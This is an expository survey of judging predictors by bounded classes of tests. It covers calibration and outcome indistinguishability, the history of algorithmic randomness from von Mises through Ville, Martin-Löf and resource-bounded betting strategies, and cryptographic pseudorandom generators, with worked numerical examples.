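# Calibration and Indistinguishability Relative to Bounded Classes of Tests

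## What it means to satisfy a limited class of tests

A predictor is a function that assigns each case a probability that some outcome occurs, such as rain tomorrow or a borrower repaying a loan. Several fields judge predictors by choosing a class of tests, usually ones that need only a limited amount of computation, and accepting a predictor if no test in the class detects an error in it. Mathematicians used this method from 1919 to define what makes a sequence of coin flips random. Cryptographers applied it in the 1980s to generators of random-looking bits, and statisticians developed a version for grading weather forecasters. It has since spread to complexity theory, markets in mathematical statements and machine learning.

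Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, described the underlying relation informally in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance", where "you" is the observer. For example, a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 percent too high. The system could follow any reasoning that revealed the error and correct its estimate. The closest familiar example is the share prices of large companies. These prices are often wrong, but anyone who believes they can reliably predict 10 percent moves a month ahead is mistaken.

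The definition permits errors of any size, as long as the observer could not have predicted their direction. A price that is efficient relative to an amateur may therefore be inefficient relative to a fund with better models.

### Why nobody can check an individual probability

A more obvious standard would require the predictor to be close to the true probabilities, but nobody ever observes those. Let x be a case, described by its recorded features, and let p(x) be the predictor's probability for it. The true probability p\*(x) is the chance, given those features, that the outcome occurs. Observers see only the outcome y, which is 0 or 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) takes this difficulty as its starting point.

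*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In the other, God chose a random set of rainy days before the start of time, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 1. No rainfall record, however long, can distinguish the two worlds. The true probabilities may therefore all be 0 or 1, and a usable standard for predictors should not depend on whether they are.

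If many cases had identical features, counting outcomes among them would help us estimate an individual's risk. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably based on women with the same gene mutation. But she also belonged to many other groups with different rates. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, works through the problem using the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. The answer depends on whether people are sorted by age, smoking and diet or by other variables. Adding detail doesn't settle the matter, because each new detail shrinks the group of people who match Sam until only he remains, and he will either die or not. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

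More data doesn't help either, without further assumptions. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considered procedures that learn from n examples and then return an interval meant to contain a new case's true probability. Suppose the interval must succeed 90 percent of the time whatever process generated the data. Suppose also that cases never repeat exactly and that the true probability happens to be 1/2 for all of them. Barber proved that the interval's average length is then at least 0.9 for every n. A procedure could match that bound without using the data, by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. As in the rain example, the data cannot rule out that each new case already has probability 0 or 1, so the interval has to reach 0 and 1. If we assume that probabilities vary smoothly with the features,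 nearby cases can stand in for repeats, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

If a model's average prediction over a large group differs from the observed rate in that group, the model is wrong, and a modest sample is enough to show it. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, build on this by asking which properties make true probabilities useful and testing predictors for those properties. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that every probability, even that of a die roll, is the output of some method of prediction. On his account, the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events in a set will occur. Of 100 events with probability 0.6, about 60 should happen, and a gambler who stakes the same sum on each only needs to care how many happen.

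### Tests, advantage and classes

A test is a procedure A that takes a case, an outcome and sometimes the prediction, and outputs a number. We run it on two streams of cases from the same source. The first stream has the real outcomes. In the second, a coin that lands heads with the predicted probability p(x) decides each outcome. The test's advantage is the difference between its average outputs on the two streams. A predictor passes the test at tolerance ε if the advantage is at most ε, and it passes a class of tests if it passes every member. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gave this property its name and calls the tests distinguishers, as many theorists do.

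Because an outcome takes only two values, the advantage has a simpler form. Let w(x) = A(x,1) − A(x,0), the change in the test's output when the outcome switches from 0 to 1. Then A(x,y) = A(x,0) + w(x)y. The first term has the same average on both streams, and the coin's outcome averages p(x), which leaves

advantage = | E[ w(x) (y − p(x)) ] |,

where E denotes the average over cases. This puts Yudkowsky's definition into numbers. The weight w(x), between −1 and 1, acts as an observer's guess about the direction of the error: positive where the observer thinks the prediction too low, negative where too high, zero where the observer has no opinion. The advantage measures how well the guesses line up with the actual errors. A predictor is efficient relative to a class if no member of the class can systematically predict its errors.

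What passing guarantees depends on the class of tests. If the class has a single test whose weight is always 1, passing requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. If the class contains every weight function, it includes the one that equals 1 where the true probability p\* exceeds the prediction p and −1 elsewhere. That test's advantage is the average distance between p and p\*, so a predictor can pass only if it is close to p\* on average.

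Calibration lies between these extremes. A predictor is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v have the outcome. The corresponding class of tests consists of all weights that depend only on the prediction. Multicalibration, a stronger condition, requires calibration within every group in a stated collection. Dawid shows that calibration can be a weak requirement. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated, and so is one who says 0 or 100 percent and is always right. The first forecaster fails a test restricted to odd-numbered days, because it rains on either all of those days or none of them.

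Classes of tests are usually limited by computing time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Exhaustive search through all strings of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, which soon becomes impossible as n grows. Theorists favour the polynomial limit partly because it hardly depends on the type of computer, and partly because a polynomial-time procedure that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. But the limit only concerns growth, so it places no restriction on procedures for inputs of one fixed length. Results about a fixed length instead bound the size of a circuit, which is the number of elementary logical operations in it.

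### Two bits and their exclusive-or

A small example shows that a predictor can pass every test in a class and still predict badly. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the outcome y be a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Given both bits, the true probability that y = 1 is always 0 or 1, and anyone who reads both bits can state it.

The first example is the predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to every case. Its squared error, the average of (y − p(x))², is 0.25. Suppose the tests can use the outcome and at most one of the two bits. Given a, the outcome y equals b if a is 0 and the opposite of b if a is 1, so it is a fair coin flip either way. The same holds with a and b exchanged. No test in this class can therefore distinguish outcomes from nature from outcomes drawn using the predictor's probabilities, so the constant predictor passes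 with advantage zero.

A test that reads both bits does better. One such test outputs 1 when the bits differ and the outcome occurs, and 0 otherwise. On nature's stream it outputs 1 half the time. On the predictor's stream the bits still differ half the time, but the outcome occurs in only half of those cases, so the test outputs 1 a quarter of the time and the gap between the streams is 0.25. A test that outputs 1 exactly when y equals a XOR b gives a gap of 0.5, the largest possible for this predictor.

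The one-bit limit is artificial, since an exclusive-or is easy to compute. Dwork and colleagues describe the general situation, in which half of all cases have true probability 1, the other half have true probability 0, and no efficient procedure can tell the two kinds apart appreciably better than guessing. Predicting 1/2 for every case then passes every efficient test, although each prediction is off by 1/2.

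A predictor that predicts 0.8 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree has clearly picked up the pattern. Its error is 0.2 half the time and zero the other half, so its mean squared error is 0.02, less than a tenth of the constant predictor's. Yet it fails the simplest test, because its predictions average 0.4 while the outcome occurs half the time. An observer who knows the overall rate but sees neither bit can tell that the predictions will be too low by 0.1 on average.

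The same observer can repair it by adding 0.1 to every prediction. The predictions become 0.9 and 0.1, their average returns to 0.5, and the squared error halves to 0.01. In general, if the predictions are too low by c on average, adding c to all of them reduces the squared error by exactly c². The weak observer can therefore improve a predictor that is far better than any the observer could build from one bit.

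| Prediction if bits agree / differ | Squared error | Largest gap: tests reading one bit | Largest gap: tests reading only the prediction | Largest gap: tests reading both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 / 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.2401 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

So neither passing nor strength implies the other. The last row, adapted from an example of Gopalan and Hu, shows that improving a predictor can make it fail. Nudging the constant predictor by 0.01 towards the truth lowers its squared error slightly but ruins its calibration, because every case that receives 0.51 has the outcome. The nudged predictions reveal whether the bits differ, so even a test that cannot read the bits can use that information. Gopalan and Hu regard such a jump in calibration error as more a defect of the measure than of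 the predictor. If the class admits only weights that change gradually with the prediction, the gap falls from 0.49 to about 0.005.

The second lesson also bears on an argument in the comments on Arbital. A commenter reasons that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task because it would correct any bias it knew of and would predict its own remaining errors better than humans could, so humans could find none that it had missed. The argument is valid, but a predictor can have low error without meeting the argument's premises. A bias remains unless something looks for it and removes it, as the 0.8 predictor shows. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected on the same page that efficiency means being smarter than the observer in every way, whereas discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The respondent conceded that efficiency is often a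 stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

A checker who sees predictions beside outcomes can compute the squared error without reading any bits, and would rank the 0.9 predictor far above the constant one. But given only the constant predictor and its error of 0.25, the checker can't tell whether the outcomes are coin flips or follow a rule that the tests are too weak to detect. Squared error is the sum of the average of (p(x) − p\*(x))², which measures ignorance, and the average of (y − p\*(x))², which measures chance. The 0.25 here is all ignorance, but it would be all chance if the outcomes were real coin flips.

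Comparing a model with a second one can reveal errors in either. Roth and colleagues prove that when two models disagree substantially on many cases, there is a large group on which their average predictions differ, and the observed rate in that group must contradict at least one of them. For example, compare the constant predictor with one that predicts 0.8 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The second model's prediction is higher exactly when the bits differ, and in that group the outcome always occurs. A checker can therefore find that 1/2 is badly wrong there by comparing the two lists of predictions with the outcomes, without reading both bits. Correcting the contradicted model lowers its squared error, and repeating the procedure brings the two models into near agreement. The procedure guarantees only agreement, and the models may still be far from the truth. Two copies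 of the constant predictor, for instance, agree from the start, so the procedure would not correct them.

A checker weaker than the predictor will often have no such rival available, only a class of tests and their results. What can that checker conclude if the predictor passes?

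## Random sequences defined by the tests they pass, from 1919

The earliest work on this question concerned which outcomes should count as evidence against a fixed predictor, one that assigns probability 1/2 to every flip of a coin. A checker sees a record of heads and tails, written as 1s and 0s. A record of a thousand 1s looks like strong evidence against the predictor, although a fair coin is as likely to produce it as any other record of that length. Mathematicians had argued over such cases since the eighteenth century, as Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009) recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*. One case was a lottery whose winning numbers were always even.

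### Collectives and selection rules

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences directly, as geometry studies lines and planes. He called these infinite sequences collectives and gave two axioms for them. First, the proportion of 1s among the first N terms must approach a limit as N grows. Second, the limit must be the same in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include a term by looking only at the terms before it, so it can include every term that follows a 1 but not every term that is a 1.

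The alternating sequence 101010… satisfies the first axiom but fails the second, because its odd-numbered terms are all 1s. The earlier example of rain every second day fails in the same way. A gambler who bet only on those terms would win every time, and von Mises wanted the second axiom to exclude all such systems for beating the odds. In the earlier notation for tests, a selection rule is a weight that equals 1 on the included terms and 0 on the rest.

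Taken literally, the second axiom excludes every sequence with limit 1/2. For any such sequence, a rule can simply list the positions of the 1s and include the terms at those positions. This rule selects only 1s, yet it never looks at the term in question. Von Mises knew that he had not proved his axioms consistent. Between 1928 and 1935 Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested, in effect, allowing only rules that compare the last few terms with a fixed pattern. An algorithm can easily generate sequences that satisfy the axiom under this restriction. Von Mises rejected the suggestion for that reason, since he did not regard a predictable sequence as random.

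Abraham Wald heard Popper present his version in Vienna in February 1935 and answered with one that von Mises accepted. Wald allowed any countable class of rules, meaning one whose members can be listed. He argued that this was enough for any purpose because a logical system has only countably many formulas for defining rules. Collectives relative to such a class must exist. On fair coin flips, each rule has probability zero of picking out a subsequence with the wrong frequency, and because the class is countable, the probability that any of its rules does so is also zero.

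Wald also showed how to build a collective from the rules. Suppose the class contains only the rule "include every term that follows a 1". The construction sorts the terms into those that the rule includes and those that it leaves out, and fills each group with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The first term follows nothing, so it is left out and becomes 1. The second follows a 1, so it is the first included term and also becomes 1. The third also follows a 1, so it is the second included term and becomes 0. This gives 11001100…, in which the terms that follow a 1 are 1, 0, 1, 0…, so the included terms are balanced between 1s and 0s. With n rules there are 2ⁿ groups, one for each combination of rules that include a term. For an infinite list of rules, Wald added them one by one at long intervals.

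A rule that looks back two terms would defeat the example, because 11 is always followed by 0. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church chose the class of all computable selection rules, which is much larger but still countable. Wald's probability argument shows that collectives exist relative to this class too, but no algorithm can generate one. Wald's construction needs a list of the rules, and no program can list exactly those programs that always give an answer.

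### Ville's gambler

Jean Ville, a French student who was also in Vienna that winter, found that selection rules cannot detect every kind of regularity. He announced the result in 1936 and published the proofs in 1939. For any countable class of selection rules, some collective has at least as many 1s as 0s in every initial segment, so its proportion of 1s approaches 1/2 from above. Fair coin flips behave this way with probability zero, because their proportion of 1s keeps crossing 1/2, by the law of the iterated logarithm. As Bienvenu and colleagues point out, Wald's own construction gives an example. Each of its groups starts with a 1 and then alternates, so the 0s never outnumber the 1s at any point in a group or in the whole sequence.

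A gambler who may choose how much to stake can profit from this. Suppose the class includes, for every number d, the rule that picks the next term whenever the 1s lead the 0s by exactly d. If d were the smallest lead that kept recurring, then from some point on every term picked by that rule would be a 1, and the sequence would not be a collective. So the lead must eventually exceed every d and stay above it. A gambler who stakes one unit on 1 at every flip always holds the starting capital plus the lead, so the gambler's capital grows without limit. The lead may still be a vanishing fraction of the number of flips, which is why it doesn't show up in any selected frequency.

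Ville therefore replaced selection rules with betting strategies. Let m(x) be the gambler's capital after a string of bits x. Bets at even odds mean that

m(x) = [ m(x0) + m(x1) ] / 2,

where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 and by a 1. The capital starts at 1 and never becomes negative, because the gambler cannot stake more than it. Ville called a function that satisfies the equation a martingale. A strategy succeeds on a sequence if its capital grows without limit.

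A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and stakes half the current capital on each bit. A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it, so twenty correct guesses in a row raise it to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Ville's inequality states that on fair bits, the probability that the capital ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, which is 1/3,325 in this example. If the gambler stops on reaching c, the average capital remains 1 because every bet is fair, but it would exceed 1 if more than a fraction 1/c of gamblers held at least c. The chance of guessing the first 20 bits correctly is much smaller, about one in a million, but the inequality also covers gamblers who sometimes guess wrong and reach 3,325 later. For this strategy, the bound is close to the true probability, which lies between 1/4,988 and 1/3,325.

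Betting can also turn a small advantage into a large sum. A test that guesses each bit correctly 51 percent of the time has an advantage of only 0.01 over the predictor that always gives 1/2. A gambler who stakes 2 percent of their current capital on each guess multiplies their capital by about 22,000 over 50,000 bits. Even an advantage that shrinks towards zero can make capital grow without limit, though more slowly, as in Ville's example.

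Ville proved that betting strategies can exclude any property that has probability zero. If a fraction ε of the strings of some length have a property, then some strategy multiplies its capital by 1/ε whenever the property occurs. For example, 2 of the 8 three-bit strings consist of a single repeated bit. A gambler can start with 1 unit, skip the first bit, and then bet everything that the second and third bits will each match the first. This yields 4 units on those two strings and 0 on the others. For a property of probability zero, the gambler divides the capital among strategies that bet on less and less probable events, all of which include the property. One strategy can therefore exclude every sequence that a countable class of selection rules excludes.

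But a single sequence has probability zero too, so every sequence has some strategy that succeeds on it. Strategies therefore need a restriction, as selection rules did. Ville's work had little influence on this problem at first. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his axioms, and admitted that he did not understand the theory of betting. By the 1950s most mathematicians started from Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms, which assign probabilities to events and do not define what makes an individual sequence random.

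### Martin-Löf's universal test and Schnorr's objection

Kolmogorov revived the subject in 1965, when he defined the complexity of a finite string as the length of the shortest program that produces it and suggested treating the most complex strings as random. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who was studying with him in Moscow, tried to extend this to infinite sequences by requiring every initial segment to have nearly maximal complexity. He found that no sequence qualifies, because the complexity of the initial segments repeatedly drops below that level.

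Martin-Löf's 1966 definition uses events of small probability instead. A Martin-Löf test is an algorithm that lists finite strings for each n. The sequences that begin with one of these strings form a set Gₙ, which must have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Gₙ, and it is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test. For example, let Gₙ be the set of sequences with 1s in the first n even positions. This set has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the sequences that fail the test are those with a 1 in every even position.

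There is a single Martin-Löf test that every sequence failing any other Martin-Löf test also fails. To build it, list all programs and treat each one as an attempt at a test. If a program is about to add a string that would push the probability of its Gₙ above 2⁻ⁿ, ignore that string. Every program then yields a valid test, and every valid test appears somewhere in the list. For each n, combine the first program's set at level n+1, the second program's set at level n+2, and so on. Their total probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻² + …, which is 2⁻ⁿ, so the combined sets form a Martin-Löf test, and any sequence that fails a listed test also fails this one. No such list exists for Church's computable rules, because there is no similar way to fix a program that never answers.

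The universal test has a practical drawback. If a sequence belongs to Gₙ, the algorithm will eventually list a string that proves it, but if not, the checker will wait forever without finding out.

In 1971 Claus-Peter Schnorr argued that Martin-Löf's definition used too broad a class of tests. He first translated the definition into betting. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no strategy succeeds on it among those whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below. Such an algorithm gives better and better lower estimates of the capital but never indicates how far off they are, so a gambler with only these estimates cannot work out the next stake. Schnorr saw no reason to ask for approximations from below and not from above, and he considered two narrower classes of tests. A sequence is computably random if no strategy with computable capital succeeds on it. It is Schnorr random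 if no such strategy succeeds at a computable rate, which means that the capital after n bets exceeds h(n) for infinitely many n, where h is a computable function that grows without limit.

Both changes admit more sequences. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random. Schnorr's proof that some computably random sequences are not Martin-Löf random contained an error, which Wang corrected in the thesis *Randomness and Complexity*. Wang also proved that some Schnorr random sequences are not computably random, and that some are not even collectives by Church's standard. In such a sequence, a computable selection rule picks out terms with the wrong frequency, but these terms lie so far apart that a gambler's winnings grow too slowly for any computable function to track.

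### Limiting the running time

No computable sequence is random in any of these senses, because a gambler who can compute the bits can bet everything on each one and double the capital every time. If strategies must also be fast, some computable sequences pass. According to Nies (2018), Schnorr briefly defined randomness relative to polynomial-time strategies in 1971, and Jack Lutz took up strategies with limited resources in 1990. A strategy runs in time t(n) if a program can compute its capital after any n bits in at most t(n) steps. A sequence is nᵏ-random if no strategy with running time nᵏ succeeds on it, and p-random if it is nᵏ-random for every k.

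An nᵏ-random sequence can be constructed one bit at a time. Nandakumar, S and Tiwari (2026), in *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems*, use a technique of Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn to set out the mixture of strategies the construction needs.

1. List all programs. Nobody can tell in advance which of them are strategies that run in time nᵏ, so run each one against a clock. If a program exceeds its time, or its outputs violate the averaging equation, freeze its capital from that point on.
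2. Mix the programs into one gambler. Give program i a share 2⁻ⁱ of the starting capital, and let it start betting only after bit 2ⁱ. At bit n only about log n programs are active, so the mixture's capital takes roughly nᵏ⁺¹ log n steps to compute.
3. Choose the next bit. The mixture's capital after a 0 and its capital after a 1 average to what it holds now, so at least one of them is no higher than that. Append the corresponding bit, and repeat.
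4. The mixture now never holds more than its initial capital of 1. Program i's share is part of that total, so the program can multiply its capital by at most 2ⁱ from the moment it starts betting. The tenth program, for instance, never gains more than a factor of 1,024.

Two strategies illustrate the third step. Each starts with a capital of 1. Strategy A always bets half its capital that the next bit will be 1. Strategy B doesn't bet on the first bit, then always bets half its capital that the next bit will repeat the previous one.

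| Bit number | Bit chosen | Capital of A | Capital of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.234 |

At bit 4, for example, A stakes about 0.19 on 1 and B stakes 0.125 on 0, so the pair loses money if the bit is 0. The pattern 010 repeats forever and ruins both strategies. But a third gambler who always stakes half their capital on 0 gains 12.5 percent every three bits, and one who notices the pattern can double their capital at every bit. Adding these gamblers to the mixture would change the sequence, but some gambler outside the new mixture would beat the new sequence.

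The full construction has the same weakness. The sequence is computable, and its first n bits take about nᵏ⁺² log n steps to produce, so anyone with that much time can predict every bit. The predictor that always gives 1/2 is therefore off by 1/2 on every bit, yet no strategy that runs in time nᵏ can profit from the error. The same thing happened in the exclusive-or example, but only because an artificial rule stopped the tests from reading both bits. Here the tests may read the whole past and lack only time, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. However, the sequence takes longer to generate than the tests take to run, whereas a pseudorandom generator in cryptography must withstand tests that run longer than it does. A market in logical statements, proposed in 2016, sets its prices by a similar method, so that a mixture of traders cannot profit.

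Giving the tests more time therefore always makes the class stricter. The sequence above is nᵏ-random but not nᵏ⁺³-random, and sharper versions of the argument separate nᵏ-randomness from nᵏ⁺¹-randomness for each k.

For the same reason, there is no universal polynomial-time strategy, meaning one that succeeds wherever any polynomial-time strategy succeeds. If one existed, it would run in time nᵏ for some k. If every bit were chosen so that this strategy gained nothing, the resulting sequence would be computable in polynomial time. A slower polynomial-time strategy could then compute the bits and succeed where the supposedly universal one fails. Martin-Löf's universal test avoids this contradiction because nobody can compute when it has finished listing, so nobody can use it to construct a sequence that passes. Nandakumar and colleagues show that a strategy can cover all polynomial-time ones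 if it is allowed any suitable time limit that outgrows every polynomial, such as n raised to the power log n.

### Measuring classes of problems

Lutz used polynomial-time strategies to give meaning to statements about "almost every" computable problem. Ordinary probability can't do this, because the set of computable problems is countable and any countable set of sequences has probability zero. *Resource Bounded Measure* (2011) describes his theory as a generalization of classical measure theory, the mathematics behind probability.

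Lutz represents a yes-or-no problem as an infinite sequence of bits, the answers to all possible inputs in order. A set of problems has p-measure zero if a single polynomial-time strategy succeeds on every one of them. There are about 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so a running time polynomial in the position along the sequence is exponential in the length of the input. The natural class to measure is therefore E, the problems that a computer can solve in 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c. E does not have p-measure zero, because for any polynomial-time strategy the diagonal construction yields a problem in E on which that strategy fails.

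For example, the gambler who always stakes half the capital on 0 succeeds on every problem for which very few inputs have the answer yes. These problems therefore have p-measure zero, so almost every problem in E has many inputs with the answer yes. Ambos-Spies, Terwijn and Zheng (1994), in *Resource Bounded Randomness and Weakly Complete Problems*, simplified such proofs by showing that, for any fixed c, the problems that are not nᶜ-random have p-measure zero. Any property that all nᶜ-random sequences share therefore holds for almost every problem in E. The same definitions work for other resources. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) also covers strategies with limited memory and strategies that can use a solver for problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

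Polynomial-time betting strategies achieve most of what Ville wanted from betting. Schnorr showed that p-random sequences obey the law of large numbers, which means their proportion of 1s approaches 1/2. Wang later proved that they also obey the law of the iterated logarithm, so a polynomial-time gambler can detect Ville's one-sided sequences.

### How the time-bounded definitions differ

Definitions of randomness that are equivalent when computation time is unlimited can differ when it is limited, and some that differ can become equivalent. Wang compared polynomial-time versions of several definitions. Lutz's requires that no betting strategy succeeds at all. Schnorr's counts a strategy as successful only if its capital exceeds some computable growth rate infinitely often, and Stuart Kurtz's only if the capital stays above such a rate from some point on. In general, Lutz's definition is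 strictly stronger than Schnorr's, and Schnorr's is strictly stronger than Kurtz's. Ko's definition is independent of all three.

On computable sequences, however, the three definitions of Lutz, Schnorr and Kurtz coincide. When the sequence is computable, so is the growth of the gambler's capital along it, and the extra condition about computable rates no longer excludes anything. Sureson (2016), in *Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness*, restored the difference by tightening that condition. The capital must grow fast enough that a time-limited algorithm in the class can compute when it will reach any given level. This produces a hierarchy of distinct notions even among computable sequences.

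Time limits also break a symmetry between random sequences. Call A random relative to B if no gambler succeeds on A even when allowed to consult B. By van Lambalgen's theorem, if A and B are both Martin-Löf random, then A is random relative to B exactly when B is random relative to A. *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem* (2017) shows that this symmetry fails under time limits. It constructs two sequences such that a gambler who consults B can succeed on A, but one who consults A cannot succeed on B because the useful bits of A lie too far along to reach in time. *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (2017) proves a related result under the assumption that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem solvable in exponential time, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved. Under that assumption, there are p-random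 sequences A and B such that B remains random to a gambler who consults A, although a polynomial-time algorithm can compute A from B.

The order in which a checker reads the record may also matter. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (2018) studies betting games, in which the gambler chooses which bit to bet on next. Even with this freedom, no polynomial-time gambler can succeed on every problem solvable in exponential time.

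Without time limits, betting and compression give the same definition of randomness, because no gambler profits from a sequence exactly when its initial segments are nearly incompressible. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) compares polynomial-time versions of the two, one measuring how fast a gambler can win and the other how far fast programs can compress the sequence. The two measures differ if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A short program may then quickly produce a long string, while a gambler who sees only the string has no fast way to find the program. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of cryptography relies on them.

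A sequence can pass every polynomial-time test and still encode a complete message. Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács independently proved that an algorithm with no time limit can recover any infinite sequence from some Martin-Löf random sequence. In 2026, Nandakumar and colleagues proved that for every sequence X there is a p-random sequence R from which an algorithm can recover X in slightly more than polynomial time, reading barely more bits of R than it recovers of X.

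At stage i of their construction, they encode the next i bits of X in a block of R that is about 2 log i bits longer. They use only blocks on which the gambler that covers all polynomial-time strategies multiplies its capital by less than 1 + 1/i², and Ville's inequality guarantees that there are enough of these. At stage 10, for instance, the block has 17 bits and 131,072 possible values. The gambler gains less than 1 percent on at least 1/101 of them, or 1,298, and the encoding needs only 1,024. The product of the permitted growth factors over all stages is less than 3.7, so the gambler's capital does not grow without limit and R is p-random.

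The reader of the message needs some computing power. Nandakumar and colleagues also considered readers that are machines with a fixed, finite amount of memory, and messages encoded in normal sequences, in which every string of bits appears as often as chance predicts. From a normal sequence, such a machine can extract only sequences in which each symbol has a definite long-run frequency, so there are messages it cannot recover, however the sender encodes them.

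## Pseudorandomness in cryptography, from 1982

Cryptographers need random-looking bits that are quicker to produce than to test, unlike the sequences built to defeat time-limited gamblers. Someone who encrypts a message must produce the bits in a fraction of a second, while an eavesdropper may spend years analysing them. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali, Manuel Blum and Andrew Yao worked out what conditions such bits must satisfy and how to generate them, assuming that certain problems in arithmetic are hard.

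Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, use a coin toss to argue that randomness is relative to the observer's computing resources. A gambler who bets while the coin is spinning wins half the time, just like one who bets before the toss, even though the coin's motion has fixed the outcome by then. A pocket calculator does not help, because the coin lands before the gambler can start a calculation. A powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed might raise the success rate to 51 percent.

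Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, compares the computational view of randomness with two older ones. Claude Shannon treated randomness as missing information, and Kolmogorov treated it as the lack of a short description. On either view, no program can stretch a short random string into a longer one that is fully random, because the output contains no more information than the input and can be described briefly by giving the program and its input. Such stretching may be possible if the output only has to look random to an observer with limited time.

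### Encryptions that no efficient test can tell apart

Goldwasser and Micali (1982) began *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* with a fault in the encryption schemes of the time, which encrypted a message x as f(x), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Such an f might still be easy to reverse on special messages such as English sentences, and f(x) might reveal part of x. Goldwasser and Micali compared this to hiding one's face behind a handkerchief, where close relatives can still recognise the person and everyone else can see their height and hair colour.

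For example, let f(x) be the remainder when gˣ is divided by a prime P, for a suitable fixed g. Recovering x from f(x) is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it appears to be hard when P is large. But the last bit of x is easy to find, because it is 0 exactly when f(x) is the remainder of a square number divided by P, and there is a fast way to check that. Such a leak would ruin a game of poker played over the telephone, because even the colour of a card has to stay secret.

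Goldwasser and Micali mixed coin flips into the encryption, so that each message has many possible encryptions. They also defined what it means for an encryption to reveal nothing about the message. Suppose some yes-or-no fact about the message is true with probability 0.7. Anyone can guess "yes" and be right 70 percent of the time without looking at the encryption. An adversary has an advantage of ε if looking at the encryption raises the success rate above 0.7 + ε. Goldwasser and Micali proved that no efficient adversary gains a noticeable advantage against their scheme, provided it is hard to recognise squares modulo a product of two unknown primes.

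They also showed that this kind of secrecy amounts to a statement about pairs of messages: no efficient test can tell the encryptions of one from the encryptions of the other. Theorists now call the relation computational indistinguishability and apply it to any two sources of strings, X and Y. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test D, the difference

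| Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] |

is negligible. This means that as the length k of the secret key grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction. The quantity 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, for instance, but 1/k¹⁰ is not. An event with negligible probability remains unlikely even if an adversary repeats the attempt a polynomial number of times.

### Generators and their seeds

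A pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time program that turns a random string of k bits, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from fair coin flips. The program is deterministic and public, so all the randomness comes from the seed.

Martin-Löf and his successors asked whether one infinite sequence is random. That question makes no sense for a single finite string, because a test could store the string and recognise it. The cryptographic definition therefore concerns the collection of outputs produced from random seeds. With seeds of 128 bits and outputs of 1,000 bits, a generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A test with unlimited time could list every string the generator can produce and output 1 only on those, which would give it an advantage of almost 1. A generator can meet the definition only because the definition limits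 the tests' running time.

The definition must also permit a small advantage. A test can pick a seed at random, run the generator on it and output 1 if the result matches the string it was given. It outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻¹²⁸ on generated strings and only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on coin flips, so no generator can reduce every test's advantage to zero. A betting strategy on an infinite sequence could build up capital from ever smaller advantages, but under this definition an advantage below the threshold doesn't count.

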